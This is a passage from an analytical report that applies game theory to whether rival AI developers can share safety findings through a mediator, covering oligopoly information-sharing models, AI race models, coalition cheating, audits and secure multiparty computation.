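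The result applies to large groups, but there are only five developers. With a threshold of three, the exchange depends on at least one of the last three developers being honest. The chance of that is 87.5 percent if each is honest with probability one half, but 27 percent if the probability is one in ten.

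## Do rivals gain by telling each other the truth?

The mediator's lottery works only if each player would rather have everyone learn the secret than have nobody learn it. Whether rival companies prefer this depends on what the others will do with the information. Economists have studied this question since the 1980s for firms that hold private data about their market. Later models of AI races add the possibility of a disaster that harms everyone.

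### How rivals react to the news

In the standard model, a few firms sell similar products, and each receives a private signal that may be inaccurate, such as the result of a market survey. The firms usually decide whether to share their signals before seeing them. They then compete once, choosing either how much to produce (Cournot competition) or what price to charge (Bertrand competition).

In Vives's *Duopoly information equilibrium* (1984), two firms are unsure how strong demand will be. Each does better to share its data, whatever the other does, if they compete on price, but to conceal it if they compete on quantity. Gal-Or's *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (1985) lets firms that compete on quantity choose how much to reveal, and shows that they reveal nothing in the only equilibrium. The incentives reverse when the uncertainty is about each firm's own costs. Gal-Or's *Information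 Transmission* (1986) shows this for two firms, and Li's *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing* (1985) shows it for quantity competition.

| Firms compete on | Data about demand for everyone | Data about a firm's own costs |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Conceal | Share |
| Price | Share | Conceal |

The pattern depends on whether rivals compete less aggressively when the firm has most to gain from it. Suppose firm A learns that demand is strong and tells firm B. If they compete on quantity, B produces more, which pushes the price down when A has most to sell. If they compete on price, B charges more, which sends customers to A when A gains most from them.

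The results reverse when firms share information about their costs. If B learns that A's costs are low, it expects A to produce a lot and cuts its own output, which benefits A. B expands when it learns that A's costs are high, but this hurts A less because A is selling little. Under price competition, B responds to A's low costs by cutting its own price, which takes customers from A when each would bring A the most profit.

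Raith (1996) combined most of this research in one general model. Currarini and Feri, in *Information sharing in oligopoly*, explain that disclosure has two effects in it. Rivals learn about the firm that discloses, which helps that firm, and they may also learn about their own prospects, which helps it under price competition and hurts it under quantity competition. (The first effect has an exception in the bottom right of the table. Currarini and Feri's simplified profit formula misses it because it leaves out that extra customers are worth less to a firm with high costs.)

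The distinction also applies to AI developers. Rivals learn about their own products from a flaw that all models share, but a developer's test results are mainly informative about that developer. It is less clear which row of the table fits, since developers compete both on price and on how much computing capacity they have built.

A firm may also share because it would otherwise lose access to the others' data. Kirby (1988), in *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms*, found that firms can all gain from such an exchange of demand data if their production costs rise steeply enough with output. Another favourable condition is that their products differ. According to Currarini and Feri, n firms that compete on quantity gain from pooling demand data if

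$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta} < \frac{2}{n+1}.$$

If the cost of each extra unit is constant, δ is how much a firm's price falls when it sells one more unit itself, and ε is how much it falls when a rival does. For firms to pool their data, ε/δ must be below two thirds with two firms and below one third with five. Five companies with nearly interchangeable products would therefore not pool their data, even on these terms.

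Two rivals might still share information only with each other. Currarini and Feri found that pairs of firms can gain from sharing, even when all products are identical, if the errors in the firms' data are related. Each member of the pair then learns something about the outsiders' data, while the outsiders learn nothing in return. The benefit grows with the number of outsiders, so firms have a reason to make side arrangements even where a general exchange would fail.

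### When firms can lie

All these results assume that a firm can hide its data but can't falsify them. Ziv (1993), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, dropped this assumption for two firms that compete on quantity and each know only their own costs. The earlier theory favours sharing in this case. But when firms can lie, each wants to announce the lowest possible costs, whatever its true costs, because a rival that believes the announcement will produce less.

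Ziv's remedy is to make the announcement expensive. A firm with low costs sells more, so it gains more when its rival cuts back and will pay more to be believed than a firm with high costs would. It could destroy the money, but the firms waste far less if they pay each other. Even then, the cost of being believed can exceed the benefit of sharing.

An AI developer's false report of a dangerous capability might persuade rivals to delay their products, much as a firm's false cost figure persuades its rivals to cut output. The report would be more believable if the developer also delayed its own product, which would be a costly signal in Ziv's sense.

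A mediator can sometimes work without costly signals. In an example from *Communication in Cournot oligopoly* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2014), two firms sell the same good at a price of 3 minus their total output. Each firm's cost per unit is either 0 or 2, and its rival cannot check which. Suppose each firm has low costs with probability 0.8 and can produce at most 0.9 units. A low-cost firm always produces 0.9. A high-cost firm produces 1/3 if it knows its rival also has high costs, but only 0.05 if it thinks its rival has low costs.

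If the firms announce their costs directly to each other, a high-cost firm earns 0.024 on average by telling the truth and 0.047 by claiming to have low costs. Lying is more profitable because a high-cost rival cuts its output to 0.05, and the liar, having heard the rival's honest announcement, knows it can produce more. If the firms instead report privately to a mediator that makes an announcement only when both report high costs, a liar never hears an announcement and has to choose its output without knowing whether its rival will produce 0.9 or 0.05. A lying firm's average profit falls to 0.018, while an honest one still earns 0.024. Without any communication, a high-cost firm would earn 0.016.

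Goltsman and Pavlov also prove that, in a broad class of such markets, no direct exchange with a fixed number of rounds conveys any information. The mediator succeeds because what a firm learns depends on what it reports. But the scheme also relies on low-cost firms having no use for the information they miss, since they produce 0.9 regardless. A developer with nothing to report, however, may need its rivals' warnings most. Withholding those warnings would give it a reason to invent a finding, but sharing them would let other developers keep their findings to themselves and still receive everything.

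Checking reports would prevent false ones, and under some conditions it would also make silence informative. Currarini and Feri describe this process for firms that can prove their costs. The firms with the lowest costs prove them, so rivals infer that silent firms have higher costs. The firms with the next-lowest costs then prove theirs, and so on until nearly everything is public. The process can fail if rivals aren't sure that a firm knows its own costs. The same doubt is normal with safety findings, because a developer that reports no vulnerability this month may not have found one.

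### Races with a common disaster

In the oligopoly models, information can at worst lower someone's profit. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how information affects the risk of disaster. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

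A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here e measures the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

If all capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety level at its capability lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Any more would tempt the second team to cut its own safety and overtake the leader. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the probability of disaster is 70 percent. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following risks for five teams before anyone's capability is drawn.

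| What each team knows | Risk if e = 1 and µ = 5 | Risk if e = 0.5 and µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 17% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 39% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell when cutting corners would win the race. With private information, where teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks but seldom win. Public information is less safe than private information in the first column, because even a strong leader takes risks when a rival is close behind. It is slightly safer than private information in the second column, where teams care less about losing and capability matters less.

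The team with the higher score always wins in this model, which leaves no room for luck in research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the two scores, state 1 wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{m k_1}}{e^{m k_1} + e^{m k_2}},$$

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning if m is 6, and 88 percent if m is 20.

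When information is public, states that find they are far apart compete less, but states that find they are close cut back sharply on safety. In the main simulation of Emery-Xu and colleagues, which has high enmity, the first effect is stronger when decisiveness (m) is below about 6, so public information is safer than private below that level and more dangerous above it. They expect decisiveness to be high when a technology builds on an existing one and progress is predictable. That describes much of current AI development fairly well, which is a reason for caution about revealing who is ahead.

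The paper's historical cases show how each effect might arise. In the 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built faster instead of giving up, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, proved publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in satellites, and the United States hurried to launch its own within four months. Each case has many other possible explanations, so the cases illustrate the theory more than they test it.

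More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which people played a simplified AI race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were ahead chose unsafe development less often, while those behind had stronger incentives to take risks. These results come from exploratory analyses, but they suggest that news of a rival's lead may not reduce risk-taking as reliably as the theory of distant competitors implies.

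Both race models fix the level of information from the start, so participants can't decide what to disclose. In practice, rivals often learn of progress late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that they can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay, once the firm deploys them. A mediator that relayed capability results would shorten this delay, which could help or harm.

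### Do shared losses align developers' interests?

Developers may not be honest about safety even though a disaster would hurt them all. Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues both assume that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, yet the participants in their models still cut corners, because each weighs the shared loss against a prize that only one of them can win.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out how large the shared loss has to be. Their report for RAND, an American research organisation, considers two countries that are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all human cognitive work. Each chooses a careful or an accelerated approach. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the careful country still comes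 first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. Accelerating against a careful rival pays if

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c.$$

Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. If both countries are careful, each can expect 60. A country that accelerates alone raises its expected prize to 76, a gain of 16 before subtracting the cost c. If c is 10, it still gets 66, which is more than 60, so both accelerate and end up with 50 each. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though both countries bear the full cost of the danger. If c is 30, accelerating alone leaves a country with only 46, and both being careful becomes an equilibrium that neither country can improve on, alone or together.

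So the objection holds if the shared loss is large enough compared with the advantage of being first. Even then, accelerating together remains a Nash equilibrium, because once one country accelerates, both lose the 30 anyway, and the other gains 16 by accelerating too. This result depends on the assumption that a second accelerating country adds nothing to the danger, which seems too pessimistic.

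*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) applies a similar logic to firms. In its model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and more firms mean more speed and less safety. Above a critical number, the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." If a firm could convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals would slow down too, and all of them might benefit.

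*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a more hopeful account of states, arguing that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, too, the choice depends on the size of the winner's advantage and the harm from losing control. The disagreement is therefore largely about how big these quantities are and what the participants believe about them, and safety findings can change those beliefs.

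### Three kinds of finding

The effect of sharing a finding depends on what it allows rivals to do. The case for sharing is clearest for defences that work for everyone, such as a filter that stops a common attack. A developer that shares one gives up a selling point and saves its rivals the work of building their own, but it becomes less exposed to accidents at other companies, including the regulation and loss of public trust that might follow. If customers choose products mainly for their safety, the loss could easily exceed the benefit.

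In Young's (2025) model in *Who's Driving?*, developers can sustain cooperation because sharing adds to a pool of knowledge that benefits them all. Young only sketches the proof. The model assumes that developers lose when rivals become more capable, but that the shared knowledge does not itself make any rival more capable. This second assumption fits a purely defensive safety technique, but not one that also makes models better or cheaper to train.

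Sharing the defence makes other developers safer unless they respond by taking more risks. The RAND model shows how this could happen. Suppose both countries are being careful because c is 30, and a shared defence lowers it to 10. Each country now does better by accelerating, so both do, and their expected payoffs fall from 60 to 50. If they were already accelerating, the same defence would raise their payoffs from 30 to 50. A defence is therefore most clearly worth sharing when rivals are already accelerating.

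None of these race models includes a vulnerability that affects every developer's AI model, and that case is harder to judge. The developer that finds the flaw gives up a head start if it tells its rivals, including the chance to advertise that only its own model is fixed. This advantage may not last long, because rivals can find the same flaw. The developer also benefits from its rivals' repairs if attackers could use their models against it. The rivals are safer if they can fix the flaw before anyone misuses it. If no fix exists, a warning may still help them restrict access, but it also gives each recipient a means of attack and makes the details more likely to leak.

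The hardest case is a capability result that reveals who is ahead. Sharing it may hurt the developer by showing rivals what is possible and prompting them to speed up, though a large enough lead could discourage them. The effect on everyone else's safety is just as uncertain, because it depends on how large the gap is and how decisive the race is. Such a result can also contain a warning. If a developer shares a finding that its model can help make a biological weapon, rivals learn both that the developer is advanced and that such models are dangerous. In the RAND example, raising both sides' estimate of c from 10 to 30 would make mutual care stable. But each side would also like the other to overestimate the danger and slow down, which brings back Ziv's problem.

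A mediator could try to pass on a warning without the news about the race by leaving out the developer's name and test scores. This offers limited protection when there are only five developers. Each developer that didn't make the finding can rule itself out, which leaves four possible sources. If two of them tell each other that they didn't make it, they can narrow the source to three, and if all four do so, they can identify it.

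## Can a coalition profit by cheating the mediator?

Even if every developer would gain from a full exchange of findings, some may gain more by taking part dishonestly. How much more depends on what the mediator does with the reports. The following game, invented for this report along with its numbers, makes this easy to calculate.

### Six developers with one finding each

Six developers, A to F, each hold one finding. Obtaining a rival's finding raises a developer's payoff by 3, and each rival that obtains the developer's own finding lowers that payoff by 1. If all six share, each obtains five findings and gives its own to five rivals, for a payoff of 15 − 5 = 10. If nobody shares, everyone gets 0.

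Suppose the mediator collects the findings and sends the pool to all six developers, whether or not they contributed. A developer that withholds its finding while the others report gets 15, and the others get 7 each. Full sharing is therefore not even a Nash equilibrium. Under this open rule, reporting always lowers a developer's payoff by 5, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to stay silent.

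The mediator does better if it sends the pool only to contributors. A lone withholder then gets 0 instead of 10, which makes full sharing a Nash equilibrium. Universal silence is also an equilibrium, because a lone contributor has nobody to exchange with. The mediator can remove this second equilibrium by promising to pay 1 to any developer that is the only contributor. Whatever the others do, contributing is then strictly better than withholding, as long as nobody leaks the pool. If everyone contributes, the mediator pays nothing. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) summarises a general result of this kind, proved by Monderer and Tennenholtz. For any Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises, a mediator can make the equilibrium strategies dominant by promising payments only for outcomes that do not occur in equilibrium.

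Developers also gain nothing by leaving together. If k of them quit the exchange and share only among themselves, each gets 2(k − 1), which is just 8 for a group of five. But the contributors-only rule fails against a coalition that keeps one member in the exchange.

### An insider who leaks

Suppose A reports its finding to the mediator and B withholds its own. A then privately trades the whole pool for B's finding. A still gets 10, since it receives all five rivals' findings and they all receive A's. B also receives five findings, but only A receives B's, so B gets 14. The four outsiders' payoffs fall to 7 each because B sees their findings but they don't see B's.

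Full sharing is therefore not strongly 2-resilient, because B gains. This swap doesn't violate the weaker definition, because A gains nothing, but the pair can arrange for both to gain. B can pay A 2, which leaves both with 12. They can also take turns withholding, or toss a coin to decide who withholds, and average 12 each. Even without payments or a second round, both get 11 if A sends B the outsiders' four findings but withholds its own, so full sharing isn't 2-resilient in the weaker sense either.

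Abraham and colleagues had good reason to require an equilibrium to withstand private communication within a coalition. Here A and B cheat only by communicating privately, since neither sends the mediator anything false.

B can profit even if A hasn't agreed to cheat. If a careless employee or an intruder passes A's copy of the pool to B, B can withhold its finding, give nothing back and get 15. The exchange is therefore not (1,1)-robust, because one player's unexplained behaviour makes it profitable for another to cheat. It isn't 1-immune either, since B can lower the others' payoffs from 10 to 8 just by withholding its finding.

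A larger coalition also needs only one contributor. Let n be the number of developers, k the size of the coalition and c the cost of each rival's obtaining one's finding. The contributor passes the pool to its k − 1 partners, who hide their findings from the n − k outsiders. Each hidden withholder gains

$$(n-k)c,$$

and the coalition as a whole gains

$$(k-1)(n-k)c.$$

| Coalition size | Gain of each hidden withholder | Coalition's total gain | Average gain per member | Payoff of each outsider |
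|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | −2 |

Coalitions of two or three members have the highest average gain and are also the easiest to organise. The value of a finding, 3, does not appear in the formulas because the colluders obtain every finding whether they cheat or not. More valuable findings would therefore not reduce the temptation to cheat, but they would increase the harm to outsiders.

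When five developers collude, the honest sixth gets a payoff of −2 and would have done better to stay away. In *Mediators in position auctions*, Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) look for mediators that guarantee that a player who uses the mediator and tells the truth never gets a negative payoff, whatever the others do. The contributors-only rule does not meet that condition.

### Expelling the cheats

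Excluding B alone achieves nothing, since B already gets everything from A. The mediator has to expel both of them. They can still swap findings with each other for 2 each, so expulsion costs each of them 8 per round and the pair 16. If the mediator catches them with probability q and expels them for R rounds, the expected loss is 16qR. Cheating for one round gains them 4, so the threat deters them when

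$$qR > \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

With a ten-round expulsion, a 2.5 percent chance of detection is the break-even point.

For a coalition of k, with v as the value of a finding, the condition becomes

$$qR > \frac{k-1}{k}\cdot\frac{c}{v-c}.$$

The threshold does not depend on the total number of developers. In the example, it rises only from 1/4 for a pair to 2/5 for a coalition of five, so large coalitions are not much harder to deter than small ones. The ratio of c to v matters far more. If c were 2.5 instead of 1, full sharing would still benefit everyone, but deterring a pair would require a qR of 2.5, ten times as much. Expulsion therefore works well for findings that developers hardly mind sharing, but poorly for findings that could help a rival catch up, such as a capability result.

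These calculations assume that developers value later rounds as much as the present one, and that the mediator carries out its threat. The honest members may not want it to, because the remaining four get 6 each after the mediator expels a pair, but got 7 each while the pair was cheating. With three cheats, expulsion doesn't change the others' payoffs, and with four or five it raises them immediately. Expelling two innocent developers by mistake lowers the total payoff of all six from the 60 per round that full sharing produces to 28.

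Fines would not cut anyone off from warnings. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz observe in *Group Dominant Strategies* that a mediator able to see every move and impose unlimited fines could make any behaviour stable, but they set this case aside because it fits almost no real situation. Rewards are more realistic. If the mediator paid slightly more than 4 for every genuine report, no coalition in the example would gain by hiding findings. The rewards would cost a little over 24 per round, and the money would have to come from outside. If the mediator instead charged its members a fee of 4 to fund them, B would not join, and A's fee and reward would cancel out.

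The mediator can't replace this money with promises it never has to keep. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz prove that such promises can protect an arrangement against groups, whatever everyone else does, only if the arrangement is already a strong equilibrium. Full sharing is not a strong equilibrium here, because of the leak. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, add that payments are practical mainly on platforms that already charge for their services, and that other settings often lack an authority that can enforce them.

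They also consider banning harmful options. In their example, two parties bargain through AI agents, and the platform forbids a tool that gives one side an advantage. Total welfare rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the welfare of the party that loses the tool falls from 3.90 to 3.85, so it would not have agreed to the ban. A ban on private swaps between developers would face the same resistance and would be harder to enforce, because a mediator can't block direct communication between developers the way a platform can disable a tool.

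### Catching the leak

To expel both cheats, the mediator has to discover that B is withholding a finding and identify A as the leaker. Any of the five contributors could be the source of the leak.

An audit can address the first problem. An inspector with access to B's test logs and records of known bugs may find something that B never reported. Traceable copies can help with the second. The mediator gives each contributor a slightly different version of the pool, so that a copy found at B points to A. Suppose the mediator audits one developer per round at random. If it picks B, it has a 50% chance of discovering the withheld finding, and then a 50% chance of finding a traceable copy. q is then 1/24, so an expulsion has to last more than six rounds to deter the pair.

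A 50% chance of finding a usable copy may be optimistic. Many findings fit in a sentence or two, and A can reword them or pass them on by telephone. Two contributors in a coalition can also compare their versions and remove whatever differs. A mark in the content would survive better than a mark in the wording. The mediator could, for instance, tell only A about a nonexistent flaw and watch whether B prepares for it. But A would waste work on the decoy, and developers who knew the mediator sometimes sent false warnings would take the true ones less seriously.

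B's behaviour may also reveal the cheating, for example if B repairs several flaws shortly after the mediator sends the pool to everyone else. This is weak evidence for any single flaw, because B may have found it independently, but the evidence becomes stronger if the pattern continues for many rounds.

### Leaving insiders less to leak

The gain from hiding a finding is proportional to c, so the mediator can also reduce it by releasing something less sensitive than the finding itself, such as a warning that says which component to update but not how to attack it. Suppose the warning is worth 2 to each recipient and lowers its source's payoff by only 0.2 per recipient. Full sharing then yields 9 instead of 10, but B gains only 0.8 by hiding its finding from four outsiders, compared with 4 before. Under the open rule, a lone withholder gains 1 instead of 5, which helps when a warning is so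 urgent that the mediator has to send it to everyone.

Aggregates, such as the total number of attacks of one type, reveal even less. They can help developers judge how common a threat is, but seldom help them repair a specific flaw. The lie described earlier for averages also works on aggregates.

Another way to lower c is to coordinate what the recipients do with the information. In *Coopetition Against an Amazon* (2020), two firms pool their customer data through a mediator to compete with a third. If both offered the product that customers most probably want, they would split those sales three ways. The mediator instead recommends a different product to each, so that each splits its sales only with the third firm. Neither has a reason to disobey as long as customers are at most one and a half times as likely to want the first product as the second. The exchange includes only two firms,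 so the example doesn't show whether the scheme resists coalitions. Competition authorities would also probably object if AI developers let a mediator assign them different products.

A stricter release rule solves the problem of the leak completely, at least on paper. If the mediator releases nothing until all six developers have reported, B's silence leaves A with no pool to leak. A coalition of k can then get at most 2(k − 1) per member on average by withholding, so no coalition of up to five can gain in total, even if its members pay one another. (Strong resilience holds only up to coalitions of four. If one developer controlled four others, it could take their findings for nothing, which would be worth 12.)

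This rule works without detecting or punishing defectors, but it is fragile. If each developer misses a round 5 percent of the time for innocent reasons, the exchange fails in more than a quarter of rounds. Relaxing the requirement to five reports out of six would bring back the original problem, because B could withhold its report and A would again have a pool to leak.

### When a developer has nothing to report

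So far we have assumed that the mediator knows every developer holds exactly one finding. In reality, a developer may truthfully say it has nothing to report. Suppose each developer has a finding with probability one half, independently of the others, and only that developer knows whether it has one.

If the mediator shares the pool with developers that have nothing to report, a developer with a finding can claim to have none. It saves the full 5 and still receives the whole pool, exactly as under the open rule. B no longer needs A's help to cheat, and any other developer with a finding can also cheat alone.

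If the mediator excludes developers with nothing to report, it shuts out half of all developers on average. Under honest reporting, the average payoff is then 2.5, compared with 5 if everyone could receive the pool. Exclusion also rewards making up findings, because a developer with none can expect 7.5 if the mediator accepts a fake one, without sharing any real information.

The alternative is to admit silent developers and check on them. If a check exposes a concealed finding with probability a, and the mediator then expels the developer for R rounds, concealment doesn't pay as long as

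$$aR > \frac{1}{2p},$$

where p is the probability of having a finding. The threshold is 1 if p is one half and 5 if p is one tenth. Rare findings are thus the hardest to protect, because an expelled developer misses little by being away.

*Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) has a broader result for mediators backed by such checks. It calls a mediator strong if players can avoid it but can't lie to it, and weak if they can misreport what they know. A strong mediator can bring about approximate equilibria in every large game, while the result for weak mediators covers only congestion games, where players compete for shared resources such as roads. Both guarantees rely on there being so many players that each has little influence, whereas a single report among six developers can greatly change the outcome.

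It is also harder to verify that a developer has nothing to report than to check a report, because someone has to search everywhere a finding might be recorded. Outside auditors, which some AI companies now hire, could do part of this. But no auditor can find what the staff never wrote down, and a developer that expects audits can avoid having findings to report by testing less. That would be worse for safety than concealment, because even the developer would not know of the danger.

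### Lies that confirm each other

A mediator may guard against invented findings by asking another developer to confirm them. This stops a lone liar, but a coalition can supply the confirmation itself. Suppose A and B each submit an invented finding and vouch for each other's. Both receive the pool, hide their real findings from the outsiders and swap them privately. They get 14 each, while the outsiders get 4. Because both gain without any payment, this violates even the weaker definition of resilience. It also defeats the rule that all six must report, because the mediator counts the invented findings as reports.

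In Ziv's model a firm had to pay to be believed, but here a partner's word does the same job for free.

The mediator can make collusion harder by choosing who checks a report. If it picks one of the other five developers at random, it picks A's accomplice B one time in five. If it picks two and requires both to confirm, a coalition of two never succeeds, and a coalition of three succeeds one time in ten. But A and B can also use this requirement to block true reports. When C submits a finding, at least one of them is among the two checkers 70 percent of the time and can claim that it failed to reproduce the result. A mediator with the expertise to run the tests itself avoids both problems.

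*Resilient Information Aggregation* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) studies how a mediator should treat conflicting reports. In its model, several senders all know the true state of the world. Each reports a state to the mediator, the mediator recommends one of two actions to a receiver, and the receiver chooses which to take. Payoffs depend on the true state and the chosen action. The mediator needs a rule that gives the receiver no reason to ignore the advice and gives no coalition of up to k senders a reason to lie.

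If k is less than half the number of senders, the mediator can believe the majority. Liars can't change its recommendation, so their preferences don't matter. The mediator can then implement any outcome that leaves the receiver at least as well off as acting without information, including the one the receiver likes best. With six senders, this protects against any coalition of two.

Once coalitions can include half the senders, the mediator may be unable to tell who is lying. If two of four senders report one state and two report another, either pair could be lying. The mediator's response must not reward either pair for creating the split. Each such requirement is a comparison: the mediator must recommend an action at least as often in one state as in another. The number of possible coalitions grows exponentially with the number of senders, but Arieli and colleagues prove that about m² comparisons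 are enough if there are m states. A computer can therefore find the receiver's best rule efficiently.

The example of the six developers shows how sudden the change is. Suppose they all know whether a new capability is dangerous, and a government agency wants to order a pause only if it is. A, B and C are behind in the race and always want a pause, while D, E and F are ahead and never want one. If at most two developers can collude, the agency learns the truth from the majority rule. If three can collude and the capability is dangerous, D, E and F will report that it is safe unless a three-to-three split leads to a pause at least as often as a unanimous report of danger. If the capability is safe, A, B and C will report danger unless the same split leads to a pause no more often than a unanimous report of safety. Both conditions hold only if a pause is no more likely when the capability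 is dangerous than when it is safe, so the mediator's advice is useless to the agency.

The result is very different if none of the six wants a pause. The mediator can then recommend one whenever at least one developer reports danger. If five developers hide a danger, an honest report from the sixth still triggers the recommendation, and if the capability is safe, no developer wants to report danger. In this model, then, a bias that all developers share is easier to deal with than opposing biases. By contrast, in an earlier model by Krishna and Morgan, which Arieli and colleagues describe, two experts advise a decision-maker one after the other, and consulting both helps only if their biases are opposed. But those experts have no mediator to combine their reports and don't act as a coalition.

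The main limitation for safety findings is the assumption that all senders know the truth. If only one developer has discovered a flaw, there is no informed majority to outvote it. Arieli and colleagues extend their results to senders with different information, provided that a sender's preferred action doesn't depend on who its partners are. In their example where this condition fails, five players each see a 0 or a 1, and all want the receiver's action to match the majority. If the signals are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, player 1 prefers action 0 when it pools information with players 2 and 3, but action 1 when it pools with players 4 and 5. Developers that combine their test results could easily change their minds in the same way. The paper also leaves open whether its methods work for coalitions that care about their members' total payoff, which is the relevant case if members can pay one another.

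### A mediator that acts for the players

The mediators considered so far pass on information, give advice or change payoffs. Monderer and Tennenholtz studied one that can also make moves for the players. As Ashlagi and colleagues explain, players may sign up to have this mediator play for them, and it then follows a rule everyone knows in advance. Its moves can depend on who has signed up. It can't force anyone to sign up, and those who don't play for themselves. If signing up is an equilibrium that no coalition can profitably leave, the outcome is called a strong mediated equilibrium.

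Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz show how this works in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 4 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0. The mediator promises to cooperate for both players if both sign, and to defect for the signer if only one does. Signing is then never worse than playing directly. If both sign, they get 4 each, and no other pair of moves would give both more. As noted earlier, a mediator that only recommends moves can't produce a strong equilibrium in such a game.

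The approach extends beyond two players. According to *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, by Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, Monderer and Tennenholtz proved a general theorem that, in symmetric games, a mediator choosing at random among the best outcomes produces equilibria that withstand deviations by coalitions. The paper illustrates the technique with jobs sharing two machines. The machine that every job prefers has no delay unless all the jobs use it, when each has a delay of 1. Without a mediator, they all use it. The mediator sends one randomly chosen job to the other machine, where the delay is slightly above 1, and the rest have no delay. With six jobs, the average delay falls from 1 to about one sixth. If any job refuses to sign, the mediator sends all the others to the preferred machine, so the job that refused is delayed on either machine.

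A similar lottery could decide which developer postpones a release to test a repair that all of them need. Developers of very different sizes would find it harder to agree on such a lottery. Davis and colleagues found that when jobs differ in size and delays can increase with load in any pattern, a mediator may offer no worst-case improvement over an ordinary Nash equilibrium, even when players can only deviate alone.

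What the mediator can see matters more for an exchange of findings. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz report that a mediator can achieve the fairest outcome as a strong equilibrium in a large class of games where players who make the same move get the same payoff. But this mediator observes every move, like a router that all moves must pass through. It would not observe the private message from A to B, so the guarantee does not apply to a game that includes such messages.

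The mediator could still help by acting for the developers, using their findings without showing them to anyone. For instance, it could run a shared filter that blocks known attacks on all contributors' models. The outsiders' findings would protect A, but A would have no list of them to send to B. If B withheld its own finding, it could obtain only A's, and its payoff would fall from 10 to 2. A and B together would get 12 instead of the 20 they get from honest reporting.

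The developers would have to trust the mediator with part of their operations, which is a much bigger step than sending it reports. A could also run B's traffic through its own access to the filter, though this would be easier to notice than a phone call. The method also works only for findings that the mediator can use by itself. A filter can block an attack without revealing how it works, but a warning that models of a certain kind can help someone build a weapon is of little use to developers who aren't allowed to read it.

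## When can developers replace the mediator by talking to each other?

Developers that can't find a mediator they all trust could try to replace it by exchanging messages according to a fixed protocol. Abraham and colleagues worked out how many players this takes. Their theorems assume that the game with a mediator already has a (k,t)-robust equilibrium.

If the mediator sends the pooled findings to every contributor, two of the six developers with one finding each can gain by cheating together, so the theorems guarantee protection only against single deviators. If the mediator instead releases nothing until all six have reported, full sharing withstands coalitions of up to five. How much of that resilience remains without the mediator depends on what the developers can use in its place.

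### Computing on shares

Cryptographers call the basic technique secure multiparty computation. It goes back to a problem that Andrew Yao posed in 1982, in which two millionaires want to learn who is richer without revealing their wealth. *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, 1988) gave a three-stage method for larger groups that builds on Shamir's secret sharing.

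1. Each player splits its private input into shares, using a random polynomial, and sends one share to each player.
2. The players carry out the mediator's rule step by step on the shares. After every step, each player holds a share of the intermediate result, which nobody knows.
3. The players send their shares of each final result to whoever is entitled to it, and that player reconstructs it.

Suppose developers A, B and C have counted 4, 7 and 9 attacks and want to know only the total. They work modulo 31, though any larger prime would do. Each picks a random line whose value at 0 is its count. A picks 4 + 5x, B picks 7 + 3x and C picks 9 + 11x. The shares are the values of these lines at 1, 2 and 3.

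| | A's share (x = 1) | B's share (x = 2) | C's share (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's count (4) | 9 | 14 | 19 |
| B's count (7) | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| C's count (9) | 20 | 0 | 11 |
| Sum modulo 31 | 8 | 27 | 15 |

Each developer adds up its own column, which requires no communication. The three sums lie on a new line whose value at 0 is the total. Once the developers announce the sums, anyone can compute the total as 2 × 8 − 27 = −11, which is 20 modulo 31. Before the announcement, A has seen only 10 and 20 from its rivals, and these are compatible with any counts. From the total, A can work out that B and C counted 16 between them, but it would have learned that from a mediator too.

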